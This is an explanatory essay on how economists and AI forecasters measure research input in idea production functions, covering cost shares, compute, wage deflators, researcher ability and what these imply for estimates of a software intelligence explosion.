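# How to count research input in models of AI-driven research acceleration

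## Research input, research output and the equation that joins them

Research input is the quantity of resources used to produce new technology over some period: the working time of scientists and engineers, the equipment and computers they use and, in recent years, the AI systems that do part of their work. Economists measure it to explain how fast technology improves. AI forecasters use it to study how much AI could speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In present-day versions of the argument, AI systems add to the effort going into AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems add more effort still. The strength of this loop depends on how much effort the AI systems add, so estimates of its strength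 depend on how forecasters count that effort.

Forecasts need a single measure of research input that counts each input according to what it contributes. This measure is called effective research input, or research effort, and is written R. Suppose that within a year a laboratory doubles its research staff, triples its computing power and runs ten times as many AI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision). Its headcount has doubled, but its research input has also doubled only if the extra computers and agents contributed nothing. Counting only computing power or only agents has the same problem. Taking a plain average of the three multiples doesn't solve it, because an extra agent may contribute far less than an extra researcher, or more.

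### The idea production function

Most work on the subject connects R to progress through an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to AI software. Economists call it an idea production function:

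dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, a common measure is algorithmic efficiency. This is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given performance, so A triples when the computation needed falls to a third. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, sets how much faster research progresses when more people work at once. Doubling research effort doubles progress per month at λ = 1 but raises it by only 41 percent at λ = 0.5. The gain is smaller because teams working in parallel pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

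The difficulty parameter β governs how ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

If β = 0, constant research effort sustains the same growth rate forever. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that constant effort can sustain, so effort has to keep rising to keep growth steady. The evidence that β is positive comes largely from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found research productivity falling in every industry it examined. Some papers, including *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), write the last term as A^φ, where φ = 1 − β.

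Growth in AI is so fast that percentages become awkward. A rise of 100 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent leaves a quantity where it started, though the two figures add up to plus 50. Log points, the natural logarithm of the multiple, avoid this because successive changes can be added. A doubling is 0.69 log points, a halving is −0.69, a tripling is 1.10 and a tenfold rise is 2.30. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 6.55 log points over seven years, or 0.94 a year, which is a factor of about 2.5 each year.

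With growth in this form, the link between input and output takes two lines. Take the logarithm of the growth-rate equation and follow it over time:

(change in ln g_A per year) = λ g_R − β g_A

In steady growth g_A stays constant, so the left-hand side is zero, and

g_A = (λ/β) g_R, or r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

The ratio r is the return to research. It is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys, and in steady growth it equals output growth divided by input growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) in full citation,

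 takes λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. The return is then 0.31, and research effort growing at 4 percent a year supports technological growth of 1.25 percent.

Any mistake in counting input therefore directly changes the estimate of r. Suppose the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency tripled in the year of its expansion, a gain of 1.10 log points, and that the year was typical of steady growth. Dividing that gain by the log growth in staff gives r = 1.58, while using computing power gives 1.0 and using agents gives 0.48.

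If a forecaster overstates past and future input growth by the same factor, the estimate of r is too low by that factor and the errors cancel in the forecast. They stop cancelling when the mix of inputs changes, as it must when AI takes over research. A forecaster who estimates r = 1.58 from headcount, then assumes that the research workforce will grow tenfold a year because the number of agents does, predicts 3.65 log points of progress a year, a 38-fold improvement. If the forecaster counts agents in both the past and the future, the prediction is a threefold improvement a year, the same as the laboratory already had.

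The ratio of growth rates equals λ/β only in steady growth. When effort starts to grow faster, progress responds with a lag, and during the lag the ratio understates r. Near the steady state, the gap closes at a rate of roughly λ g_R a year. With λ = 3/4, the gap takes 23 years to halve if effort grows at 4 percent a year, but ten months in a laboratory that triples its effort annually. This is consistent with Erdil and colleagues' finding, derived from the exact solution, that dividing growth rates works well when input keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

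The choice of input measure has to rest largely on reasoning about how research works, because the data often can't settle it. Erdil and colleagues would ideally choose whichever measure makes the equation fit best, but they often found that no measure fitted significantly better than λ = 0, a version of the equation in which research effort has no effect. The candidate measures can differ a great deal. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. A count of researchers also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments.

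### Adding up unlike inputs

Growth accounting, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s for the output of whole economies, is a principled way to combine inputs. It uses each input's elasticity, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If research effort has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to computing power, one percent more computing power yields 0.6 percent more research effort. Growth in R is then the sum of each input's growth multiplied by its elasticity.

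Nobody observes these elasticities directly, but under certain conditions we can infer them from a laboratory's budget. Cunningham and colleagues set out the argument for AI research. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same extra research. If the last dollar spent on computers bought more than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could save money by hiring less and computing more. At the cheapest mix, each input's price is therefore proportional to the extra research that one more unit brings. Total spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so it is proportional to that extra research times the quantity.

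The last step needs constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles R. The quantities just described then add up to R itself, by a result known as Euler's theorem, and each input's elasticity equals its cost share, the fraction S of total research spending that goes to it:

g_R = S_1 g_1 + S_2 g_2 + …

Constant returns is a weaker assumption than it may look, because R is an index with no natural units and λ already captures the loss from doing more research at once, including the work that large research programmes duplicate.

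Take two inputs, with invented shares. A laboratory spends 40 percent of its research budget on staff and 60 percent on computing power for experiments. Staff doubles and computing power triples:

g_R = 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.94 log points

Research input has grown about 2.5-fold. If the shares of staff and experiments were reversed, it would have grown 2.35-fold, so the total is not very sensitive to the split between them. It is more sensitive to the share spent on agents. If agents take 5 percent of the budget, and staff and experiments divide the rest as before, a tenfold rise in agents brings total growth to 2.7-fold. If agents take 30 percent, total growth is 3.8-fold. Most of the uncertainty in the laboratory's total comes from the agents' share of the budget, which AI companies do not publish.

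By the same rule, g_R also equals growth in research spending minus the share-weighted growth in input prices. If a laboratory's budget doubles and computing gets cheaper while other input prices stay the same, its research input more than doubles.

Cost shares are more trustworthy when laboratories choose their inputs well. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if a firm does not minimise costs, its shares still reflect its beliefs about what each input is worth. This is more reassuring for inputs with a long record than for agents whose usefulness changes within months. A laboratory that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price will also spend less on them than their contribution warrants, so their cost share will understate the elasticity.

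### Three uses of computing power

Computing power, or "compute", has three uses that enter the equations differently. Experimental compute runs research experiments, such as trial training runs that test a new method at small scale. Inference compute runs AI systems that have finished training, including the agents that write code and analyse results. Training compute produces the final version of a model.

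Experimental compute is a separate input to R, like laboratory equipment. Inference compute enters R as cognitive labour, the thinking and programming that people or AI systems do. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is A × K / c, where K is inference compute and c is the computing power that one copy requires at the start. Better software raises A, which enlarges the workforce without new chips. Training compute is not part of R in these models, because it makes the next model more capable but does not by itself produce better algorithms.

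Confusing the three leads to misreadings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" to mean only inference compute, and warns that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experimental or training compute would stop an acceleration. Totals can also hide large shifts in how compute is used. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham et al.). That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but a count of OpenAI's chips would still not have shown the change.

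### When one input outgrows the others

Cost shares describe small changes around a laboratory's present mix. Forecasts about AI concern large ones, such as a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour with the same number of chips. The result then depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual way to build it in is the constant-elasticity (CES) function. For experimental compute K and cognitive labour L it reads

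R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. Some papers use a parameter ρ instead, with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough planning can make up for experiments the laboratory cannot run. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers without computers soon run out of useful work. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^γ L^(1−γ), in which each input's share of cost is constant.

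The table gives the multiple by which R grows when labour expands and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1, with equal weights.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour's elasticity after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | 0.76 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.09 |

Before the expansion, all three cases have the same cost shares, half for labour and half for compute, and in each one percent more labour adds half a percent to R. We therefore cannot tell them apart from a single year's budget. We might be able to from a series of budgets, because when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, its share of spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. The bottom row also shows a ceiling, which matters a great deal for whether explosive progress is possible.

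### The simplest condition for a software intelligence explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with computing hardware held constant. Tadepalli's formal version also holds the number of human researchers constant and requires the growth rate of technology to keep rising as technology advances, which rules out a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for progress that becomes infinite in finite time. In the basic equation with constant exponents, the same condition produces both.

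To find that condition, suppose AI systems do all the research and no other input matters. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth-rate equation gives

g_A = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r = 1, technology grows at a constant exponential rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

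Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a toy model in which AI researchers each write one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed for the first doubling. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

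When r is below 1, progress slows over time but can still be fast at first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, software initially doubles in a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because a fixed stock of hardware puts some physical limit on what software can achieve.

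The record of the laboratory described at the beginning implies an explosion if we count staff as the research input (r = 1.58) and a fizzle if we count agents (r = 0.48). If we count computing power, the result is exactly on the boundary between the two.

Two assumptions behind the condition are questionable. The first is that research effort is proportional to software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this follows directly when A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. However, existing estimates of r for AI are based on the efficiency of training them. Gains in training efficiency produce more capable systems rather than more of them, and any conversion from capability to an equivalent number of researchers is a guess.

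The other is that labour is the only input that matters. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour grows than when every input does. Under Cobb-Douglas, if experimental compute takes 60 percent of a laboratory's budget and stays fixed, doubling cognitive labour adds only 0.28 log points to R instead of 0.69. A return measured on total input would then have to exceed 2.5, not 1, before progress accelerated. This affects how to read the best-known historical estimates, those of Bloom and colleagues, because they measured input by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

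## Research spending divided by the researcher's wage

Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether a fixed amount of research still produces a fixed rate of technological growth. For each technology they studied, they divided its growth rate by the research effort behind it and called the result research productivity:

research productivity = g_A / R

In the idea production function with λ = 1, the growth rate divided by research effort equals θA^(−β), so this ratio falls as technology advances if β is positive. Bloom and colleagues took growth rates from familiar statistics such as crop yields. Effort was harder to measure because firms and governments usually report research in money. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided each year's research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers that year to get a number of "effective researchers".

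### From dollars to researchers

Dividing research spending by the researcher's wage gives the number of researchers that the whole budget could hire if the industry bought nothing else. Clancy (2023), in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Either budget could hire 1,000 scientists, so research effort is 1,000 in both years. It is still 1,000 if half the money goes on equipment and materials and only 500 scientists work there.

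The amounts in this example already exclude inflation. Anyone who corrected only for consumer prices would therefore conclude that research effort had quadrupled. To see what is wrong with that conclusion, consider an economy where ideas are not getting harder to find. It devotes a constant share s of its output Y to research, and each unit of output spent this way adds the same amount α to technology:

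dA/dt = α s Y

If the workforce L is constant and capital grows in step with output, then output is proportional to technology, Y = kAL. Substituting this and dividing by A gives

g_A = α k s L

Every term on the right-hand side is constant, so technology grows at a constant rate. Research spending, sY, grows at the same rate as technology. Dividing g_A by spending would therefore make research productivity appear to fall every year, even though we assumed it is constant.

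Dividing by the wage solves the problem. If workers receive a constant share m of output, the wage is mY/L, which also rises in step with technology. Spending divided by the wage is then sL/m, a constant number of people, and the growth rate divided by that number is constant too. So a fall in research productivity on Bloom and colleagues' measure means that a constant number of people can no longer sustain constant growth, and is not caused by the economy's growing wealth.

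### How equipment enters

This measure divides all research spending, including spending on equipment, by the researcher's wage. A $300,000 microscope therefore counts as three effective researchers when the wage is $100,000. Within a single year, this is reasonable for a laboratory that minimises its costs.

Using this method over decades requires an assumption about prices. In the model above, research uses the same general output that the rest of the economy consumes, so equipment gets cheaper relative to wages at the same rate as technology improves. Spending equivalent to a constant number of effective researchers therefore buys more equipment every year. That extra equipment keeps the growth rate constant, but the measure does not count it as extra input.

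Growth accounting adjusts research spending for the prices of all inputs. Dividing by the wage gives the same answer only if every price rises as fast as wages. Suppose wages rise by 4 percent a year, equipment prices stay flat and a laboratory spends half its budget on each. If the budget grows by 10 percent a year, effective researchers grow by 6 percent, while the quantity of inputs grows by 8 percent. The 6 percent figure is fine for working out how many people a growing economy must devote to research, but a forecaster estimating what additional inputs would achieve should use the 8 percent figure. The gap is widest where equipment prices fall quickly, as in computing, so the deflator there has to include the price of compute.

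Even in a laboratory with no equipment, the effective number of researchers would differ from the headcount, because each researcher is weighted by pay. A scientist who earns twice the average counts as two, and if a growing field has to recruit less able people, they count for less because they are paid less.

The wage is also only a proxy. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least four years of college, whatever their occupation, and extend the series back to the 1930s using GDP per person. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional. In that case the series understates how much the wage of a researcher of given ability has risen, and research effort has grown less than the measure implies.

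*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compares research spending divided by the researcher's wage with the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. In the United States, the two have grown at very similar rates since 1950, so the choice between them matters little for the whole economy, though more for an industry whose budget shifts from salaries to machines.

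### The case studies

Bloom and colleagues applied the same calculation to the whole US economy, particular technologies and individual firms. The table lists some of these cases and the β each implies if λ = 1.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
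| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | – |

For the economy, output is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Input is national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mainly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. Effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year. Most of that fall reflects the 23-fold rise in effort, which would have cut research productivity 23-fold even if TFP growth had held steady. Slower TFP growth accounts for a further factor of 1.8. Research productivity rose slightly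 in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 0.35 log points a year. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant and added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted only a fraction of the budget, based on the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Sustaining the doubling took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

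The estimated increase depends heavily on whose research is counted. Applying the patent adjustment to every firm lowers it to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. For Intel alone, effort rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects Intel taking over research that other firms had done before.

The agricultural cases have a similar problem. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on breeding better corn grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, but corn research grew only 5.3-fold if protection against weeds and pests is included. Research productivity for corn fell substantially by either count. But for cotton, research effort including crop protection grew only 1.7-fold, and research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year.

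In medicine, Bloom and colleagues first measured output by the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year. They used the number itself instead of its growth rate because it has shown little trend. Pharmaceutical companies' research spending, divided by the wage, rose 9-fold. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures cancer research input by counting published clinical trials instead of dividing spending by a wage, because research spending could not be separated by disease. Each trial publication corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Productivity had risen in the decade before 1985, which suggests that ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder. The size of the decline also depends on the input chosen.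 The number of all cancer publications grew only 3.5-fold, and productivity measured against them fell by a factor of just 1.2.

### Estimating β

If research productivity falls as A^(−β), its percentage decline is β times the percentage growth in technology. For chips, productivity falls by 6.8 percent a year while density grows by 35 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or 0.2. For the US economy, productivity falls by 5.1 percent a year while technology grows by about 1.65 percent, which gives the published β of 3.1. The 2017 working paper gives a value of 3.4.

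Each doubling of technology reduces research productivity much less for chips than for the economy as a whole. Research productivity still falls faster for chips because the industry has gone through so many doublings. Bloom and colleagues think that demand for better chips, which are useful almost everywhere, made ever larger research programmes worth paying for.

All these values assume that λ = 1. For the whole economy, β falls to 2.4 if λ = 3/4. To see why the two parameters move together, rearrange the growth-rate equation:

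β g_A = λ g_R − (change in ln g_A per year)

Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, while the growth rate of technology shrank by about 0.8 percent a year. With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 4.3 + 0.8 = 5.1 percent, and dividing by 1.65 gives a β of 3.1. With λ = 3/4, the right-hand side is 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0 percent, and β is 2.4.

These averages give one equation for two unknowns. A 23-fold rise in effort may have failed to speed up growth because researchers duplicated one another's work or because the remaining ideas were harder, and every pair of values on this line fits equally well. Separating the two explanations would require data from periods in which effort grew at very different speeds. Bloom and colleagues therefore assume a value of λ and calculate β from it. They prefer λ = 1, partly because wages already give less able recruits a lower weight, and partly because duplication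 may be less severe when research expands gradually. They also note that economists have not agreed on a value and that some have considered values above 1.

The return to research, r = λ/β, hardly depends on this choice. It is 0.32 with the first pair of values and 0.31 with the second. But anyone using these numbers in an AI forecast needs to take λ and β from the same calculation. Combining β = 2.4 from one with λ = 1 from the other would give 0.42, about a third too high.

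The wage series has a larger effect on r. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues recalculate the results with annual wage growth one percentage point higher, as a rough correction for the changing ability of graduates. This lowers the economy's β from 3.1 to 2.5 and raises r from 0.32 to 0.40. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead gives a β of 2.6 and an r of 0.38. Bloom and colleagues call the results broadly similar, which is fair when the question is whether research productivity is falling. In a forecast, however, the higher r means up to a quarter more growth in technology from the same growth in research effort.

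The uncertainty about whose research to count is even larger for chips. The value of r is about 5 with the 18-fold rise in effort, 7.3 with the 8-fold rise, and 2.6 with Intel's research alone. All three calculations use the same rate of technological progress.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some critics accept the data but not the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, questions why constant research effort should be expected to produce constant percentage growth. Clancy illustrates the disagreement with a simplified history of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Since yields started at around 100 bushels and ended near 150, growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 percent a year. Ideas therefore got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' benchmark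 of constant percentage growth, but not by a benchmark of constant absolute gains.

In the idea production function, constant effort produces constant absolute gains when β = 1. The dispute is therefore about whether ideas count as getting harder to find when β exceeds 0 or only when it exceeds 1. The economy-wide estimates of 2.4 and 3.1 exceed both thresholds, while the estimate for chips exceeds only the lower one. Bloom and colleagues defend their benchmark because standard growth models predict constant percentage growth from constant effort, but they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The objection concerns the scale used to judge output and doesn't affect the count of researchers.

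Bloom and colleagues assume that λ = 1, which affects the input side. With a lower value, a 23-fold rise in effort amounts to less than a 23-fold rise in useful research. But with λ = 3/4, the economy's research productivity still falls by about 4 percent a year. They point out that even halving the growth of effort, which they consider extreme, would leave a clear decline in most cases.

A different objection to the input measure, dating from the late 1990s, is that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so researchers may be spread over more projects. The number working on each product and their productivity could then stay constant even though the total number of researchers keeps rising. This is the main reason Bloom and colleagues went beyond national data to crops, chips and diseases, where they could compare progress in one technology with the research devoted to it. They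 also followed 469 listed companies over three decades. Research effort within these firms rose 3.8-fold on average, and research productivity, based on growth in sales, fell 9.2-fold. Research on entirely new products could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers had gone into improving old ones, but Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely.

#### Disputes about output

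Other critics question whether the chosen statistics capture technological progress. Clancy reports Kressel's objection that transistor density is only one aspect of a chip's performance, and that much recent research has aimed at energy efficiency. Clancy also cites Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. Evidence from medical research partly rebuts this objection, since the field moved from one type of treatment to another and still needed more trials for each year of life saved. TFP should also reflect new technologies, but many other things affect it. Vollrath attributes much of its slowdown in the United States since 2000 to causes such as consumers' shift towards services and workers' declining willingness to move.

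Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from growth. They linked patents to census records of US firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending also rose, from 0.26 to 0.48, so the percentage increase in patents associated with 1% more spending almost doubled. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. The decline in growth was in the part that patents did not explain.

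A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, based on an earlier version of this work, argued that markets are at fault. A country's productivity depends on how good its best firms are and how much business they win. Decker and colleagues found that individual US firms had kept improving at their earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attributed most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. If so, good inventions could be as common as before but add less to growth. The reasons for the change are unclear, but may include market power and regulation.

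If this is right, TFP understates how fast ideas are growing, and a β of 3.1 is too high. But markets would have to keep much of the growth in ideas from showing up in TFP. For research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s on the original benchmark, ideas would now have to be growing 23 times as fast as they were then, whereas TFP growth has slowed by less than a factor of two. Even over the shorter period that Fort and colleagues studied, research input tripled, so constant productivity would require growth in ideas to have tripled too.

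Their patent figures also do not show that β is zero. Patents per dollar measure the absolute number of new ideas per unit of effort, which rises with technology in the idea production function with λ = 1 whenever β is below 1. If patents are a reliable count of ideas, a rising ratio is evidence against a β of 3.1 but fits a β of 0.5. Patents may not be reliable, because firms keep some inventions secret and patents differ enormously in importance. Fort and colleagues address the differences in importance by counting citations and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and find similar increases.

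The argument about markets is weaker where output is a technical quantity. A new seed raises average farm yields only if farmers buy it, so poor adoption could explain part of the result for corn. Chip density and the algorithmic efficiency of AI software do not depend on market shares in the same way.

#### Disputes about the wage and what the money buys

Fort and colleagues also adjust research spending for consumer prices instead of wages. They argue that skilled wages rise partly because workers become more able, so dividing by those wages would remove a real improvement in research input. Since wages have grown faster than prices, their measure of input grows faster than one deflated by wages. This choice makes the rise in research productivity they find smaller, because patents per effective researcher would have risen even more than patents per dollar.

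Deflating by consumer prices instead of the wage is a weak test of the original finding. The blog Nintil did this and reached the same conclusion, as expected, because consumer prices rise more slowly than wages. A slower-growing deflator makes research effort grow faster, so research productivity falls more steeply. Overturning the result would take a deflator that grows faster than the wage, and the tests that used one lowered β only to about 2.5.

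No deflator can correct for a change in the purpose of research. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on "defensive" research to protect their market position. This spending counts fully as research effort, even if it was unlikely to advance the technology. If its share has grown, measured research productivity has fallen for a reason unrelated to how hard ideas are to find, and r is too low for a laboratory that spends its whole budget on advancing the technology.

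## Adjusting human researchers for ability, training and tools

A headcount gives every researcher the same weight, whatever their skill. Growth accounting corrects for skill with a labour-quality index, which the economists Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches developed in the 1960s. For its productivity statistics, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups hours worked by age, education and sex. It multiplies the growth in each group's hours by the group's share of total wages, then adds up the results to get growth in labour input. Wage shares serve as weights for the same reason that cost shares do in a research budget. The difference between growth in labour input and growth in total hours is the change in "labour composition".

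### A laboratory that doubles its staff

A laboratory employs 50 senior researchers at $200,000 a year and 50 juniors at $100,000. It then hires another 100 juniors at the same pay. Headcount doubles, which is 0.69 log points. The number of juniors triples, and their share of the wage bill rises from 33 to 60 percent, an average of 47 percent over the period. So

growth in labour input = 0.53 × ln 1 + 0.47 × ln 3 = 0.51 log points

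Quality-adjusted labour has grown 1.67-fold, which is 0.18 log points less than headcount. The difference comes from the change in labour composition, which means the average researcher now counts for 17 percent less than before. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same period in steady growth, r is 2.1 with quality-adjusted labour and 1.58 with headcount. The weights treat two juniors as a substitute for one senior, which is reasonable for small changes, though some work may be beyond any number of juniors.

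To measure quality-adjusted labour, the wage bill has to be divided by the pay of a researcher of fixed quality. The laboratory's wage bill rises from $15 million to $25 million, so if that pay is $150,000 throughout, labour rises from 100 to 167 researchers. Dividing by the laboratory's average pay, which falls from $150,000 to $125,000, would instead give a rise from 100 to 200, which is just the headcount with no adjustment for quality.

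The index also depends on how statisticians draw the groups. For detailed industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics simply adds up hours, so a more skilled workforce shows up as higher total factor productivity. Grouping by sex treats any pay gap between men and women as a skill gap, even where discrimination explains it. Changes within a group do not affect any index of this kind. If the typical 30-year-old with a master's degree is less able now than in 1960, measured labour composition stays the same.

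### Self-selection into research

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure how the average ability of researchers changed as their numbers grew. Researchers made up 0.6 percent of the US labour force in 1960 and 1.4 percent in 2017. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, the expansion must have drawn in less able recruits.

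Their main source is the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work. Ekerdt and Wu counted as researchers those in science, engineering and related occupations whose main activity was research or development. The public data start only in 1993, so they calculated the proportion of researchers in each occupation and applied it to census records going back to 1960. They used three patterns in the data:

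- College graduates rose from 10 to 37 percent of the labour force, while the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6 percent to under 4 percent. Research therefore grew because more people went to college.
- Pay became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates. The variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 in the first group and 0.24 in the second.
- Between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned about 20 percent more than those who remained in other work.

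Ekerdt and Wu fitted these patterns with a Roy model, a standard model of how people sort themselves into occupations. Each person has a general ability that pays off only with a degree, and separate talents for research and for other graduate work. People go to college if the expected gain exceeds the cost, then choose the career that suits them better. The model holds the distribution of talent in the population fixed from 1960 to 2017 and changes only the rewards and costs. Any change in researchers' average ability therefore comes from changes in who chooses research.

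The result depends mostly on the rise in pay inequality. If the additional graduates had been as able as earlier ones, expanding college would not have widened the spread of pay, so a larger increase in the spread leads to a larger estimated gap in ability. Job changers earned less than other researchers. If they were close to indifferent between careers, the marginal researcher is probably less able than the average one.

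In the fitted model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from the expansion of college education. Research also took a smaller and more select share of graduates, which slightly raised average ability.

#### From ability to β

A 49 percent fall in ability over 57 years is 0.67 log points, or about 1.2 percent a year. Ekerdt and Wu quote 0.86 percent, which is the total percentage divided by the number of years. They take growth in the number of researchers as 2.6 percent a year and technological growth as 1.5 percent. With λ = 1, the headcount gives β = 1.72. Subtracting the loss of ability leaves input growth of 1.4 percent a year and lowers β to 0.93. In their notation, φ rises from −0.72 to 0.07.

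About half of the measured fall in research productivity is therefore due to falling ability, and the abstract of the revised *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* also gives a figure of half. In the standard growth model that Ekerdt and Wu use, with the population growing by 1 percent a year, adjusting for ability raises predicted long-run income growth from 0.58 to 1.08 percent a year.

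The return to research, r, rises from 0.58 to 1.07, just over the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. Even if a figure for the whole economy applies to AI, this result is fragile. Ekerdt and Wu also describe the growth in researchers as sixfold, or 3.1 percent a year, which would make r about 0.76. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort grew faster still, and it needs the same correction because its wage deflator does not account for the falling ability of graduates. If ability had declined at this rate since the 1930s, their r would rise only from 0.32 to 0.42, close to the 0.40 from their own rough correction.

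#### How solid is the estimate?

In the model, the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates comes from selection. Employers may also have started paying more for the same difference in skill, in which case ability fell by less. Pay inequality also rose among workers without degrees, though by less, so a cause common to the whole labour market is plausible. Ekerdt and Wu reply that inequality in that group mostly reflects factors specific to it.

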